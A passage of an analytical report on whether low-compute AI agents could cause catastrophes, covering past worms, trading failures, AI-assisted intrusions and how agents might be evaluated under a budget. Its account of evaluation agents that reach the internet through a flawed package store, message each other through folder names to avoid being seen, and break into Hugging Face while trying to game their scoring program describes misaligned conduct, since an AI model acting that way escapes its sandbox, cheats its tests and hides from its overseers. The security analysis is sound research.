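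The time available for that search is just as uncertain. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would be long enough to make many copies. But that figure comes mostly from intrusions by humans, who have reason to avoid detection, and an agent that scans thousands of machines would be much easier to notice.

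## What have real incidents shown?

Real incidents can show how much damage an agent does after breaking in, which the experiments did not test. The most damaging incidents on record involved programs with no learned model.

### Worms that followed fixed rules

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. According to the US appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to show that security was weak without disturbing anyone's work. The worm checked each machine for an existing copy of itself and normally went no further if it found one. Morris expected administrators to fake the presence of a copy to keep the worm out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. But copies reached the same machines far more often than he had expected. A machine reached 70 times would collect about ten extra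 copies. The extra copies used so much processor time that many machines stopped working.

By the usual estimate, the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. The court estimated that dealing with it cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about two days. Morris had sent out instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

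WannaCry, the 2017 worm that struck Britain's health service, scanned for Windows machines whose file-sharing service it could reach. It broke in with an attack program called EternalBlue, encrypted the files, demanded a ransom and spread to other machines. Before doing any of this, it checked whether a certain web address existed, and stopped if it did. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address on the first day, which halted most of the spread. By then, according to a 2017 report by Britain's National Audit Office, WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million.

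NotPetya followed about six weeks later. Attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Like WannaCry, it used EternalBlue, but it also collected passwords from each infected machine and used them to log in to others. A single unpatched computer could expose a whole network of patched ones if an administrator had logged in to it. The shipping company Maersk alone expected to lose between $200 million and $300 million, and a former White House official put the worldwide total at about $10 billion. NotPetya had no off switch like WannaCry's. Companies disconnected their networks and rebuilt thousands of machines.

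All three worms followed simple rules, but people had done the difficult work beforehand. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue before someone stole and published it, and NotPetya's makers had broken into a software company to plant a malicious update. These cases show that a program with no training compute can cause billions of dollars in damage if people build enough expertise into it.

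### Trading programs with too much authority

Two financial accidents involved no attacker. In the first, on 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the main US share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, so the program sold faster. If volume rose from 100,000 to 200,000 contracts a minute, its target rose from 9,000 to 18,000, even as the price fell.

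Share indices fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at clearly unrealistic prices. The selling program was probably not the only cause, since a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market that day with large orders that he meant to cancel.

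In 2012, engineers at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, which still contained an old trading function. The function was designed to keep sending orders until it had filled a customer's request, but years earlier engineers had moved the code that counted the filled shares. Without a working count, the function kept sending orders after requests had been filled.

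According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight lost more than $460 million before it stopped the orders, and needed outside investors to rescue it.

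Neither program was sophisticated. Both already had permission to trade, so they didn't have to break into anything. No compute threshold, frontier evaluation or company AI safety framework would have applied to either. The Commission fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access, whatever software they use.

### An attacker who let DeepSeek choose the targets

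In 2026, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a server whose owner had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. This is the best-documented case of a criminal delegating decisions to an openly available Chinese model. It came to light because the agent, when asked to share some files, mistakenly published its owner's entire working folder, including passwords, attack programs and logs of its own decisions.

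In one log, from 7 May, the agent worked with no recovered human instruction after the first task. It started with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a published attack program, used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find 84 installations, and identified one that ran a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it required a setting that the owner had not switched on. The agent then compared ten product families and searched for popular new attack programs. It chose n8n, a tool for automating office work, which had about 25,000 exposed installations in China.

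The agent sampled about 100 of those addresses, checked the software version on roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. The attack needed an upload form that worked without a login, but every form the agent found required one. It tried more than 50 other targets without success before the log ends.

The attacker succeeded elsewhere by working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowly failed, since looser settings on the targets would have let it in. That is true of the targets it tried, but the agent had also chosen n8n partly because the attack program was popular, and found the login requirement only after it had started. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes, which seems too high an estimate for version checks on 40 addresses. An ordinary script could have done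 those checks, but it could not have changed the plan after the first attack failed.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but this attacker used the company's hosted service, so DeepSeek could have cut off the account. Unit 42 does not say which version the attacker used. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold, although a newer version may have taken more compute to train. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested earlier DeepSeek models and found that they complied with most malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing refusals. These tests correctly identified the weakness but did not restrict the attacker's access. Unit 42 thinks the attacker chose DeepSeek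 because it had few safety controls. OpenAI believes the same person also had an account with it. Its systems refused requests from that account and disabled it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke much further into a real company, but they were frontier models running inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research prototype that was never intended for release carried out most of the intrusion. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was similar in scale and was then OpenAI's newest flagship.

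OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They could install software from a shared store, and discovered they could leave messages for one another in the names of its folders. They then used a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet.

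*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own passwords when they processed it. A second flaw let the agents run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative access in several clusters of servers. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

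Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the attack, a reconstruction of about 17,600 separate actions. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents had already worked out their flags but believed that the program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

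OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to agents that were scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the software store. They repaired the store, and testing resumed two days later. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, after a new alarm, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

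The harm was limited for such a deep intrusion. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with the public models or datasets it hosts, though the company had to rebuild servers and replace many credentials. OpenAI also lost control of one of its own research clusters and halted work on the prototype.

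Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asks how the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In both cases, the people responsible misjudged what their software would do. But Morris meant the worm to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court held that this intent was enough to convict him even if he had not meant to cause damage. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and one reader of Schneier's post points out that this would make intent much harder to prove.

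The incident also shows the limits of the three safeguards when a frontier model is involved. It happened during a frontier evaluation, and the evaluators had switched off some protections to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rates GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, so the danger was no surprise. The safeguards for that rating were designed for released models, and neither model was running with them. McCandlish said the 10²⁶ compute threshold had left this incident outside regulation.

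OpenAI attributes most of the activity to agents that ran on a large model and used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, so these were not low-compute agents. The company expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability soon. For now, the intrusion is evidence about what large models can do together and how quickly they can compromise a system with ordinary flaws.

### Small models in attackers' hands

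A tool discovered in June 2026 comes closer to a working low-compute agent. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Sysdig watched someone use a badly configured model server to make decisions for an automated attack tool. The server ran Ollama, a popular program that runs open-weight models on the user's own hardware and requires no password by default. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could see how it was designed.

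The harness divides an attack into narrow stages, such as identifying a program from its greeting message, writing an attack for one flaw, or finding passwords in a stolen file. In one version, the model can only propose attacks, and ordinary code decides whether they worked. To check, the tool runs a harmless command on the target and looks for its output between two unusual marker words. Repeated attempts require a reliable test of success like this one. Once an attack succeeds, the agent can reuse it with other commands.

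The tool requested at least seven models, including open-weight ones with 4, 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but Clark does not identify which one responded. The largest was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 modified to stop it refusing requests. Using Meta's figure of about 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model, which is below the European threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

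The tool's author played a substantial role, repeatedly adding stages and rewriting instructions during the first eight-hour session. All the targets were on private practice networks, and Clark concedes that the purpose may even have been legitimate, apart from the stolen computation. The case therefore shows that people are building such agents, but not that they have used them to do harm.

Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, caught a more clearly hostile attempt in March 2026. Someone used one of its decoy model servers to run Strix, an open-source security-testing agent, against the website of a French auction house. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was directing the agent. Zenity does not name the model the attacker requested.

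In two other cases, the model is known but had much less to decide. One is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. It used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands for searching computers and stealing documents. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that the malware reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, which needs no credit card. LameHug's author had fixed the prompts in advance, so the model mostly translated a plan into commands. Training the model took about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the formula and the developer's figures for training data.

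The other case is a ransomware sample from 2025 that relied on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, which OpenAI had left out of its worst-case tests. CyberScoop reported that the security company ESET judged the sample a likely proof of concept and had seen no attack that used it. The sample turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

| Incident | Model | Human steering | Compute threshold | Evaluation or safety framework | Result |
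|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | None towards Hugging Face | Outside California's rules, according to McCandlish | Occurred during an evaluation; OpenAI's framework covered Sol | Deep intrusion, limited data loss |
| Hermes Agent, 2026 | DeepSeek, version unknown | First task only, as far as logs show | Unknown; V3 is below 10²⁵ | Government tests of earlier versions; no framework known to apply | Agent's attacks failed |
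| Tool on hijacked server, 2026 | Unknown; open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters requested | Author kept revising the tool | Open models requested are probably all below 10²⁵ | None known to restrict the user | Practice targets only |
| Strix, 2026 | Unknown | Probably some | Unknown | Unknown | Blocked |
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Steps fixed in advance | Below 10²⁵ | None known to restrict the user | Data theft, extent unclear |

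### How much do missing reports prove?

Simple programs have thus caused losses in the billions, while there is no documented case of a low-compute AI agent causing severe harm. This is partly because worms have had almost forty years to do damage, whereas the 27-billion-parameter model that broke into machines and installed itself in Palisade's tests dates only from 2026.

Investigators also learned about most of these AI cases through luck or unusual access. Unit 42 could read the DeepSeek logs because the agent published them by accident. Sysdig's researchers saw the attacker's instructions only because the attacker borrowed a server they could observe. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions but could not tell whether the attacker used a hosted or an open-weight model until OpenAI came forward. If an attacker runs a small model on a home computer, there is no provider to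 come forward, and the victim sees only the commands, which may look like those of a person or an ordinary script.

Security companies produce most of the reports, and they see best what happens on their own products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on Google's incident investigations, its own research and its Gemini models. Google can find misuse of Gemini in Gemini's records, but not misuse of a model running on someone else's machine. These companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to publish alarming cases and to describe failed attacks as near misses. The published reports may therefore miss inconspicuous uses of small models and exaggerate the known ones.

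The absence of reports is much better evidence about very large harms than about how often small models assist in ordinary crime. A company may never learn which model helped a thief steal its passwords, but nobody could overlook another NotPetya, and investigators would analyze its code within days. If each copy carried its own model, they would find a file of many gigabytes on the victims' machines. If the model ran on a remote server, they might not be able to identify it, but they would still see from the code that the agent had requested instructions from somewhere. It is therefore unlikely that a self-spreading AI agent has already caused damage on that scale without anyone noticing.

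## How strong is the case that cheap agents cannot cause a catastrophe?

Programs with no learned model have already caused billions of dollars in losses. Whether low-compute agents could cause a catastrophe therefore depends first on how much harm counts as one, and people who argue about this often have very different amounts in mind.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

California's SB 53 sets the lowest threshold for harm among the usual definitions of catastrophe. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack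 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion, ten times the law's threshold for damage. Some of that was lost business, which a court might not treat as lost property, but a tenth of the total would be enough. NotPetya would still not qualify as a catastrophe, because the definition excludes any incident that doesn't involve a frontier model, however many people it kills. We use only the definition's scale, so "the legal scale" below means 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from any kind of agent.

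The collapse of civilisation, meaning a lasting loss of government, trade and basic services across much of the world, would be a much larger event. Researchers have no agreed threshold for it. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of what could kill everyone, notes that even the broader term "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. A common rough guide is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 16 million times the number in SB 53.

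Human extinction is larger still, and it differs in kind because no one survives. Even a disaster that killed 99.9 per cent of people would leave about 8 million alive.

### Errors add up over long tasks

The most common technical reason to doubt that low-compute agents could cause a catastrophe is that small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps, and a 0.7 per cent chance of completing 500. A plan to bring down a civilisation would presumably take more than 500 steps, and a small model makes more errors than a large one.

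The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a model of real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which published them with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR measures the length of a task by the time a person needs for it, and an agent's 50 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that the hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute for an agent that has not yet failed, stays constant throughout a task. Success then decays like a radioactive material:

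S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the probability of completing a task of length t, and h is the 50 per cent horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull, to METR's data:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that survives the early part becomes less likely to fail. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. He accepted that this evidence overturned the constant-hazard model. The table shows how much difference this makes.

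| Length of task | Success with constant hazard | Success with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6.3% |

METR's published figures fit the Weibull better than a constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. METR found a ratio between a sixth and a quarter, which corresponds to κ between about 0.63 and 0.82.

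If attempts were independent, an attacker who wanted a 90 per cent chance of completing a task ten times as long as the horizon would need about 2,360 attempts with a constant hazard, but only about 36 with κ = 0.6. Needing so few attempts would greatly weaken the argument from accumulating errors.

But a curve can also fall even if no task gets easier as the agent proceeds. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. An agent fails 28 per cent of these tasks within the first hour. Of the runs still going after ten hours, only 7 per cent fail in the next hour, because almost all runs on the harder tasks have already failed. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such mixtures can produce exactly the curves that METR and Hamilton fitted, so we cannot tell from the curves whether the hazard falls within a task.

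Zhao instead looks at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the hazard probably rises within the task. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and the results for all five frontier models in the earlier of two data releases pointed to a rising one. This finding depends on several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that runs launched at different times are independent. In the later release, the result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks on which people had been timed. Zhao adds that the apparent rise may mean only that tasks get harder for an AI faster than they get longer for a person.

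Experiments that vary task length directly give some support to the simple picture, in which success falls by a constant factor per unit of length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found this pattern in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply at a critical length, and strong models stayed almost perfect until then. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model.

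If Zhao's mixture is the right explanation, the 6.3 per cent in the table consists mostly of long tasks that are easy for the agent, and thirty-six attempts at a hard task would mostly fail in the same way. Making many attempts would still help an agent that can choose among thousands of targets, because it needs only the easy ones, but it would not help an agent that must complete one particular plan.

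Errors also accumulate much more slowly when the agent can detect and correct them. If a test catches nine in ten errors in the 99 per cent example and the agent redoes those steps, about one step in a thousand still goes wrong. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Such tests are common in computing but rare elsewhere. METR's researchers noticed that agents struggled in messier environments without clear feedback.

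A self-spreading agent does not need one long plan. Each break-in is a fairly short task, and one copy's failure does not stop the others. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), the worm's developers say that parallel attempts made up for the many that failed. The way errors accumulate over long tasks therefore gives little reason to rule out a self-spreading agent causing a billion dollars of damage, though it is a good reason to doubt that a small model could carry out a months-long plan in the physical world.

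### Defenders have better models

Small agents will face defenders who use large ones. Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, had found more than 10,000 software flaws. Anthropic said the model had increased its partners' rate of finding bugs more than tenfold. If defenders repair flaws with the best models while attackers search for them with models a year or two older, the attackers should find less and less to exploit. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the worm study, told Scientific American (*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*) that AI can help repair the weaknesses it helps a worm to find.

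CleverHans Lab, the Toronto group that led the worm study, wrote that cheap attacks make every machine on the internet a potential target, if only as a base for the next attack. Several security specialists were less alarmed. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had also doubted the realism of Palisade's tests, said that monitoring, login barriers and other controls could change the outcome dramatically in a real company (Goldman 2026, *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*). O'Reilly called the study a warning sign, not a surprise. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet said that a worm would have more difficulty in real networks than in a laboratory because real networks are so inconsistent (TechTarget, *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*). Horwitz expects attackers to use AI first for separate parts of an attack,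 such as choosing a flaw to exploit or writing a deceptive email.

These specialists earn their living from security, so they had little commercial reason to play down the threat, which makes their calm more credible. But they object mainly to the test network, and that objection does not show that real defences are good everywhere. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security, who also advised against panic, told TechTarget that large companies tend to have old systems, forgotten devices and exceptions to their own rules, where known flaws survive.

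Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit institute for machine-learning security, was more alarmed than either of them and called the worm "bigger than Mythos". He thinks most defenders know what to do but lack the money. Ari Herbert-Voss of the security start-up RunSybil disagreed. He told Goldman that most organisations already know of more flaws than they can repair and struggle to identify the ones that matter. If he is right, better models for finding flaws may help less than one would expect from the figure of 10,000, unless models also help organisations rank and install repairs.

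Defenders can stop a worm without repairing every vulnerable machine. Suppose each copy can try 100 machines before someone removes it, and a third of its attacks on vulnerable machines succeed. If 10 per cent of machines are vulnerable, each copy produces about 3.3 new copies and the worm grows. If repairs cut that share to 2 per cent, each copy produces about 0.7 and the worm dies out.

That calculation assumes that vulnerable machines are spread evenly. If they are concentrated in one group, such as small hospitals that use the same old equipment, half the machines in that group might be vulnerable. Each copy would then produce about 17 new ones inside the group, even if the average across the internet were very low. Better defensive models make a worldwide epidemic less likely, but they offer much less protection to organisations that have not used them. They also do nothing about a badly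 designed agent that already has permission to act, as Knight Capital's trading program did.

### Can a cheap agent pay for itself?

An agent needs computation, and somebody has to pay for it. The usual way to estimate whether an agent is worth running is to divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. With a constant hazard, the cost of one success is

c × t × 2^(t/h)

where c is the agent's cost per hour of human work that it attempts. If a person charges w per hour, the same task costs w × t. The agent is cheaper as long as 2^(t/h) is less than w/c.

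If the agent costs $20 per hour of work and a person costs $160, the ratio is 8, or 2³, so the agent is cheaper for tasks up to three times its horizon. Cutting the agent's cost tenfold, to $2, raises this limit only to 6.3 horizons. With κ = 0.6, the limits are about 6 horizons at $20 and 22 at $2, so the conclusion depends heavily on which curve is right.

Checking an agent's work can cost more than the computation that produced it. If a person at the same wage spends 12 minutes checking each hour of attempted work, that adds $32 an hour. With a constant hazard and the original $20 for computation, the limit on task length falls from 3 horizons to 1.6. Even with free computation, it would be only 2.3. An agent that tried to fund itself by selling its work would face the same checking costs, or lose customers because of unchecked mistakes. It would also have to compete with companies that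 sell the same service using much better models. A small model that must fund itself in an open market therefore looks like a weak threat.

The worm's developers reply that an agent can instead steal computation from its victims' machines, which reduces "the attacker's marginal cost to zero", according to their paper, quoted in iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*. Nicolas Papernot, who led the study, told Engadget that hackers have usually had to concentrate on the most valuable targets because their time and computing power were limited. If an extra attack costs nothing, hackers have no reason to skip less valuable targets.

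Stolen computation is free but limited, because a worm can use only the suitable machines it captures. In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the GPUs themselves. Copying a large model between machines can also reveal the worm, as O'Reilly argued about Palisade's agents, and Wilkes recommends that companies watch for unexpected use of their GPUs. An agent that steals computation therefore avoids paying for it but risks discovery, which might limit the agent more than cost would if it has to survive for months.

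An attacker with motives other than money may not need the agent to make a profit, and many individuals could afford the $3,360 it costs to run one continuously for a week at $20 an hour. A hacking agent also doesn't need a human to check its work, because it can test whether it has gained control of a machine. The economic argument that cheap agents cannot cause a catastrophe is therefore fairly strong for agents that must support themselves indefinitely, but weak for agents that a person pays for or that do their damage within a few days.

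### Past disasters were contained

Sceptics can also point to almost forty years of experience with computer failures. The worst effects of the Morris worm, WannaCry and the Flash Crash ended within days, and even NotPetya's victims rebuilt their networks. Societies have also survived far worse disasters, such as the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people without ending government or trade.

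However, going 38 years without a civilisation-ending computer disaster does not rule out a substantial risk. If the annual chance of one had been 7.6 per cent since 1988, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one, because 0.924³⁸ is about 0.05. The record is even less informative about extinction, since nobody would be alive to report it. The way people recovered from past failures is better evidence of resilience. They had backups and spare equipment, and could get help from places the failure had not reached.

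Correlated failures threaten those resources. Suppose a region has ten hospitals, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing its computers on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the failures come from a flaw in software that all ten share, the chance is close to 1 in 100, and no neighbouring hospital would then be able to take the patients.

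Adaptive agents could make such failures harder to contain, because repairing one flaw would not stop them as it stopped WannaCry. Agents built on the same model might also misread an event in the same way, just as copies of the worm tended to fail on the same machines. These shared errors could help defenders if the agents are attackers, but not if they are trading programs or hospital assistants.

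A simultaneous failure of many hospitals or banks could easily exceed the legal scale. It would still be a long way from the collapse of civilisation, because computers, unlike people, can be rebuilt. Civilisation could collapse only if the failures outlasted stocks of food, fuel and medicine, or caused physical damage that took years to repair. None of the agents in the experiments or incidents has come near causing either.

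### The worst outcomes need plans and materials

An agent cannot kill people with text alone. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states guard closely. A biological attack needs living material, equipment and practical skill. In the trial that CSIS describes, access to a frontier model did not significantly change how many people completed the laboratory work. To cause extinction, a weapon would also have to reach remote communities and people who had isolated themselves. A small model with little ability to plan seems one of the least likely causes of such an event.

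An agent's ability to copy itself does little to change this, because a worm that spreads to a million office computers still has no pathogen. A September 2025 study, as reported by Live Science, argued that an agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can copy itself.

But access to tools can make up for an agent's lack of ability. The most plausible part of the "humble rock" argument is that an agent can operate specialised biology software without having the knowledge built into that software. The person who gives the agent its goal may also supply the plan. The person, agent and software could then be dangerous together even though the agent alone is not, and testing the agent without its tools would reveal little about the danger.

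After the design stage, someone must still obtain the DNA, turn it into a working organism, grow it and release it. These stages are slow, mistakes can be hard to detect, and retries use up materials. An agent might pay a commercial laboratory to do part of the work, but someone at each supplier could notice and refuse. A strong tool replaces some expertise, but the agent would still need materials and helpers. The remaining protection depends on suppliers checking their orders, which not all of them do.

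The scarcity of dangerous equipment offers no protection when an institution that already has it connects an agent to it. A fixed-rule program with authority to launch missiles could cause a catastrophe without obtaining uranium or forming a plan. This possibility is the hardest to dismiss in principle, but its likelihood depends on military decisions about command systems, and experiments with small models provide no evidence about those decisions.

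### Are frontier systems the more important worry?

Even someone who accepts all these replies can argue that low-compute agents deserve little attention. Frontier models are better at everything a small model can do, and only they are likely to outwit determined opponents over a long period. Safety researchers and regulators with limited time should spend it where the expected harm, meaning probability times size, is greatest. California's legislators took a similar view in 2025, when they wrote in the findings of SB 53 that the law should track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

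The legislators also warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. They therefore set a priority for 2025 without claiming that small models would stay harmless.

The comparison of expected harm also leaves out how much extra effort would reduce each risk. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier systems account for ten times as much expected harm as low-compute agents, and that another million dollars could remove either 0.1 per cent of the frontier risk or 2 per cent of the low-compute risk. The money would then prevent twice as much expected harm if spent on low-compute agents. If nothing effective could be done about small models, it would do more good at the frontier. Work on a neglected risk can therefore be worthwhile even if the risk is not the largest.

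Some defenses work against both frontier and cheap agents. When a company fixes a software flaw, neither a frontier agent nor a simple worm can exploit it, and a DNA supplier can screen orders without knowing what kind of agent placed them. The argument about priorities is much stronger against extending frontier developers' duties to thousands of small developers, and those duties would still miss an anonymous attacker.

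### Where the disagreement lies

The six arguments differ greatly in how far they apply to each size of catastrophe.

| Sceptical argument | Legal scale | Collapse of civilisation | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate | Weak, since many short attacks are enough | Moderate | Strong if it takes one long plan |
| Defenders have better models | Moderate, but protection is uneven | Fairly strong | Limited, as it mainly concerns computers |
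| Agents cannot pay for themselves | Weak | Moderate for agents that must last for months | Moderate for the same reason |
| Past disasters were contained | Fails, since NotPetya exceeded $1 billion | Fairly strong | Weak as statistical evidence |
| Plans and materials are scarce | Weak | Moderate | Strong, unless an institution supplies them |
| Frontier systems matter more | Concerns priorities, not possibility | Concerns priorities | Concerns priorities, and has most force here |

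If a catastrophe is defined by the damage figure in law, the case that low-compute agents cannot cause one is weak. A program that used no training compute has already exceeded that figure, and adding a small model gives an attacker more ways in. How often attacks will cause that much damage is uncertain, and depends mainly on whether the owners of the weakest systems can repair them before small models become much better at breaking in. People have good reason to be calm if they expect defensive AI to reach small hospitals and old factory equipment within a year or two, but not if they expect it to stay with large companies.

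People disagree about collapse mainly over whether damage to computers can last longer than society can manage without them. The evidence favours the sceptics, since every major outage so far has ended while most of the world was still working. Their case would be much weaker if someone showed that one agent could keep power or water systems down for months, across many countries and against active defenders.

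The risk of a weak agent causing extinction depends almost entirely on whether it could gain access to something that does the difficult part for it, such as a biological design tool with willing suppliers or a weapon under automatic control. A low-compute agent is very unlikely to cause extinction without that access. If it had access, the amount of computation used to train it would be a poor indicator of the danger.

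## How should agents be tested when the limit is a budget?

In a cost-bounded evaluation, testers fix a budget and search for the best result anyone could get with it. This puts them in the position of an attacker, who has a goal and a sum of money and can use any model, harness or ordinary script that the money will buy. Testers in a frontier evaluation start instead with a model and find out what it can do. Under a fixed budget, a small model in a good harness competes directly with a large commercial one.

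### The procedure

Evaluators first choose a threat actor (a type of person or group who might do harm) and give it a budget. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with a seven-figure budget when they tested gpt-oss. A lone hobbyist might have $100 and a small criminal group $10,000. The budget should include a deadline, because an agent that needs a year to succeed is of little use to most attackers. To test low-compute agents, evaluators can also require everything to run on one GPU.

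Evaluators then include every model and harness that this actor could obtain. They test commercial models with safeguards on, since a hobbyist would face those safeguards too. They should also test heuristic agents, such as published attack scripts. The worm experiments did not include a heuristic agent for comparison, which would have shown how much the language model added.

Part of the budget goes on improving the agent before the test, for example by rewriting its instructions or training the model further. The agent must practise on different tasks from those in the test, or its score will partly measure memory. An attacker with more targets would spend more on preparation. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so that a success costs $40 on average. If $36 of preparation raises the success rate to 7 per cent, a success costs about $28.60, and the preparation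 has paid for itself by the fourth success.

Finally, evaluators run the agent many times and record how much of the budget it had used when it succeeded. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn these records into a curve, which gives the share of runs that succeed within each budget up to the maximum. If the curve is still rising at the maximum, the final score is only a lower limit on what the agent can do, so evaluators should publish the whole curve.

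### Improving a small model for $36

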